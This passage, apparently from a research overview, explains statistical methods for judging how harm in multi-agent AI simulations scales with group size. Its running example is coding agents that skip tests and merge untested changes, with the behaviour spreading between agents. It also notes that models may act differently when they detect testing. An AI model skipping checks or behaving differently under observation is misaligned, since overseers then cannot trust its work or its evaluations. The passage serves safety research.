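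Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small language models at each size, with different random seeds, for *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. On an addition task, the models clustered into those that could handle longer numbers than they had trained on and those that couldn't. The most common result jumped at a certain model size, but the share of successful models mostly rose gradually. A researcher who trained one model per size could have found a smooth trend or a sudden jump, depending on the seeds. Multi-agent simulations carry the same risk when runs end in one of two very different states, so researchers should publish the results of individual runs as well as the average.

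### Jumps that come from the measure

A cut-off can turn a gradual change into an apparent threshold even with thousands of runs. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo made this argument about individual language models in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). Other researchers had reported "emergent" abilities, which seemed to be absent in small models and to appear suddenly in large ones. Schaeffer and colleagues pointed out that many tests gave credit only if the whole answer was right. If a model gets each of L tokens right with probability p, independently, it gets the whole answer right with probability

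$$P(\text{all correct}) = p^L$$

If each token in a five-token answer is independently correct with probability p, the whole answer is correct 3% of the time at p = 0.5, 33% at p = 0.8 and 77% at p = 0.95. The expected number of wrong tokens, 5(1 − p), falls steadily from 2.5 to 1 to 0.25.

When Schaeffer and colleagues scored GPT-3's arithmetic by the number of wrong tokens, performance improved more smoothly with model size instead of jumping. They also used more test questions and found that small models that had seemed to fail completely scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two measures, neither of which gives partial credit.

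The any-harm probability and unanimity depend on group size in a similar way, with agents in place of tokens. In the coding example, suppose the company counts a run as failed if agents merge more than 20% of changes without testing them. The next table assumes results are normally distributed around each average with a standard deviation of 5 points. The averages for 80 and 160 agents come from a saturating curve explained below.

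| Agents | Average share merged untested | Runs that count as failed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 8% | 0.8% |
| 20 | 11% | 4% |
| 40 | 14% | 12% |
| 80 | 17.5% | 31% |
| 160 | 20.2% | 52% |

The average roughly triples, while the failure rate rises from almost zero to more than half. With 20 runs per size, the researcher would probably see no failures at five or ten agents and might conclude that a new danger appears above 20 agents.

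Later work disputes how much this argument explains. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, object that counting wrong tokens is a poor test of arithmetic. A model that answers 2724 instead of 9724 may have only one token wrong, but its answer is off by 7,000. They also point to tasks on which performance jumped even under measures that give partial credit. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports sudden improvement on continuous measures once a model's pre-training loss (its error in predicting text) falls below a certain level. Zhao and colleagues also still found their clusters when they replaced accuracy with a continuous measure of error.

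A jump in a multi-agent simulation's results may be real, but it needs checking with a graded measure. The cut-off may also be what people care about, as when a server crashes above a certain load. Reporting both the graded measure and the cut-off measure shows how often the serious outcome happens and whether the behaviour behind it changed gradually.

### Fitting small groups and predicting large ones

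The company wants a figure for 500 agents, so the researcher fits curves to the results for the growing server and visible log. With the baseline fixed at 4%, three common forms fit well. The harm rates are in percent:

$$\text{Power law: } 4 + 0.85\,N^{0.675}$$

$$\text{Saturation: } 4 + \frac{20.2\,N}{N+40}$$

$$\text{Logistic threshold: } 4 + \frac{10.2}{1+e^{-(N-14)/7}}$$

The power law keeps rising as agents are added, although a harm rate can't exceed 100%. The saturating curve levels off gradually, and the logistic curve rises mostly around 14 agents and then flattens.

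| Agents | Result | Power law | Saturation | Logistic threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6% | 6.5% | 6.2% | 6.2% |
| 10 | 8% | 8.0% | 8.0% | 7.7% |
| 20 | 11% | 10.4% | 10.7% | 11.2% |
| 40 | 14% | 14.2% | 14.1% | 14.0% |
| 80 | not yet run | 20.3% | 17.5% | 14.2% |
| 160 | not yet run | 30.1% | 20.2% | 14.2% |
| 500 | not yet run | 60% | 23% | 14.2% |

Every curve comes within 0.6 points of all four results. With 50 runs per size and a standard deviation of 5 points, each result has a standard error of 0.7 points, so the data are too imprecise to distinguish the curves. The curves' predictions for 500 agents differ by a factor of four.

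The three predictions are within one point of each other at 30 agents but span six points at 80, so running 80 agents would distinguish the curves much better than testing another group size within the original range. The researcher should fix the curves' parameters and publish their predictions before those runs. A result of 17% would favour saturation and count heavily against the other two. Runs with 160 agents would then test whichever curve predicted best. Bertalanič and Fortuna's law passed a test of this kind for teams of up to 30.

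Researchers who study how language models improve with size and training data have more experience extrapolating from fitted curves, and their work gives reasons for caution. In *(Mis)Fitting*, Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) surveyed 51 papers and found no consensus on how far a fitted law remains accurate beyond its data. Among the papers that reported it, the number of data points behind each law ranged from four to several hundred. Only 28 of the 51 papers described how they fitted their curves.

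Even a single formula can give very different predictions, depending on how it is fitted. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) constructed a dataset for which two fits of the same formula both scored within 1% of the best possible score. When the fits were extended to 300 times the largest amount of computing power in the data, their estimates of the computing power a model would need to reach the same performance differed 75-fold. Mlodozeniec and Frei recommend reporting the range of predictions from all nearly optimal fits. In the coding example, the researcher could resample whole runs, refit all three curves each time, and give the company the full range of predictions for 500 agents.

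*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, advises checking whether a fit's errors follow a pattern, because a pattern can reveal a change that the formula leaves out. The power law above is too high at five agents, too low at 20 and slightly too high at 40. This may mean that the data bend more than the curve does, though four points are too few to be sure. The same text warns that a fitted power law doesn't identify the mechanism, so even a successful prediction wouldn't show that agents copy each other, as hiding the log can.

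If the researcher instead studies the sizes of individual outbreaks, such as how many agents copy each skipped test, a power law would describe how often outbreaks of each size occur, not how an average changes with N. Researchers often fit a straight line to such data on logarithmic axes, but Goldstein, Morris and Yen, in *Problems with Fitting to the Power-Law Distribution*, found this method biased and inaccurate. They recommend maximum likelihood, which chooses the constants that make the observed data most probable. *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (2007) adds a test of whether the data are compatible with a power law, and a comparison with other distributions.

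### Finite-size scaling

Finite-size scaling, a method from statistical physics, tests whether results from different group sizes are versions of one curve. It needs a second quantity that the researcher can vary at every size. In the coding example, this could be x, the share of agents instructed to skip every test. The researcher records how often most of the other agents copy those agents. The table gives invented values of x that produce the same result at each size.

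| Runs in which most others follow | 100 agents | 400 agents | 1,600 agents | $(x-10\%)\sqrt{N}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 6% | 8% | 9% | −0.4 |
| 50% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0 |
| 84% | 14% | 12% | 11% | +0.4 |

Plotted against x, the curves get steeper as N grows. Plotted against the last column, they coincide. The general form is

$$P = f\bigl((x-x_c)\,N^{a}\bigr)$$

where $x_c$ is the threshold share, a is a constant and f has the same shape at every size. If one f fits every size, one mechanism probably governs them all. The value of a gives a clue to the mechanism. Here it is ½, as it would be if random differences between runs blur a fixed threshold, because such differences shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$.

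Tanaka's formula for small biases implies a different rescaling, because the bias h appears only in the product $hN$, where N is the number of agents. With one word per message and a learning rate of 0.2, the favoured word should win 62% of runs with ten agents and a bias of 0.01, and also with 100 agents and a bias of 0.001. If results for different numbers of agents matched at equal values of $h\sqrt{N}$ instead, the formula would describe the wrong mechanism for those agents.

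Zhang and colleagues' market simulation provides real data for a partial test. Multiplying the threshold share of harmful traders by $N^{0.222}$ gives about 13% with 100 traders and 12% with 2,000, so the rescaled thresholds nearly match. A full test would also check whether the proportion of collapsed runs rises equally steeply on the rescaled axis at each market size.

The debate experiments by Bertalanič and Fortuna rescale exposure (peers multiplied by rounds) instead of group size. On the arithmetic problems, two peers for six rounds led to nearly the same agreement as four peers for three rounds, as their theory predicts. The match was looser on multiple-choice questions, where agreement differed by up to 0.13 between combinations with an exposure of four, mainly because single-round debates led to more agreement. Team size also still had a small effect.

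With only two or three sizes, a researcher can often make the curves overlap by adjusting $x_c$ and $a$. A stricter test is to estimate both constants from the runs with 100 and 400 agents, then check whether the results for 1,600 agents fall on the same curve. If they don't, something besides the number of agents may have changed. For example, the log may have become too long for the agents' context window.

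### Toy games and deployment

A simulation can pass all these tests and still be a poor guide to real systems. *Agent Properties for Multi-Agent Safety*, a 2026 ICLR workshop paper by Cecilia Elena Tilli of the Cooperative AI Foundation, argues that toy experiments with current models can't provide robust evidence about how advanced agents will behave in real settings.

In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, Tilli explains why cooperativeness is hard to measure. Classic games such as the prisoner's dilemma are too simple to generalise from, but in more complex games cooperativeness is easily confused with general reasoning ability. Models also respond to wording that has nothing to do with the incentives, and they have probably seen the classic games in training. Current models aren't very strategic, so they may cooperate only because they fail to notice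 that defecting would benefit them more. A model may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested.

A scaling law fitted to one model's results may depend on that model's strategic ability. If agents cooperate in groups of 100 because they miss an opportunity to exploit the others, the fitted curve reflects that weakness, and a more capable model could follow a different curve at every group size. Testing the curve on held-out larger groups wouldn't reveal this, because the same model plays in all of them.

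Tilli proposes studying the properties of agents instead. Researchers would measure how a property affects the outcomes of interactions, and separately how strongly a given model has it. The properties she lists include an agent's willingness to punish others for breaking norms, its ability to judge whether others are trustworthy, and how easily others can exploit it. Researchers can test one property in many tasks, which makes the result less dependent on a particular game and may make the test harder for the model to recognise.

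*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* gives a different reason for using simple games. Flint and colleagues keep the interaction minimal and fixed to isolate the effect of population size from changes in context. The mechanism was harder to identify in their more realistic version, which included conversation. They also acknowledge that the biases they measured are specific to the task.

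This defence supports claims about mechanisms better than claims about numbers. The naming game shows that testing only one group size can miss a reversal of bias, but a company can't use it to predict the group size at which its own agents' bias would reverse.

The two approaches also overlap. Flint and colleagues predicted population behaviour from responses to memories, which are properties of a single model in Tilli's sense. Tilli accepts that simulations are useful for checking whether agents with known properties interact as predicted. *The Science of Agent Networks*, a research agenda from her employer, the Cooperative AI Foundation, calls for models that predict how safety-relevant properties vary with population size, including possible phase transitions.

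Measuring an agent's properties in isolation won't be enough if they change with group size, as majority force did for some models. Tilli's workshop paper allows for this by including properties that appear only in relation to other agents. The researcher would have to measure these at several group sizes, with enough runs at each.

For the coding agents, a combined approach would begin by measuring how often one agent skips a test after different waiting times and after seeing different numbers of skipped tests. A simulation based on those responses would predict the harm rate at 80 and 160 agents, and live runs would test the predictions. The company could then increase the number of agents in stages, compare each stage with the prediction, and stop if the harm rate left the predicted range. It would have to repeat the measurements whenever it changed the model. It would also have to check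 how many agents were actually interacting, since the agents in the July 2026 Hugging Face incident were meant to work separately but ended up sharing a message board.
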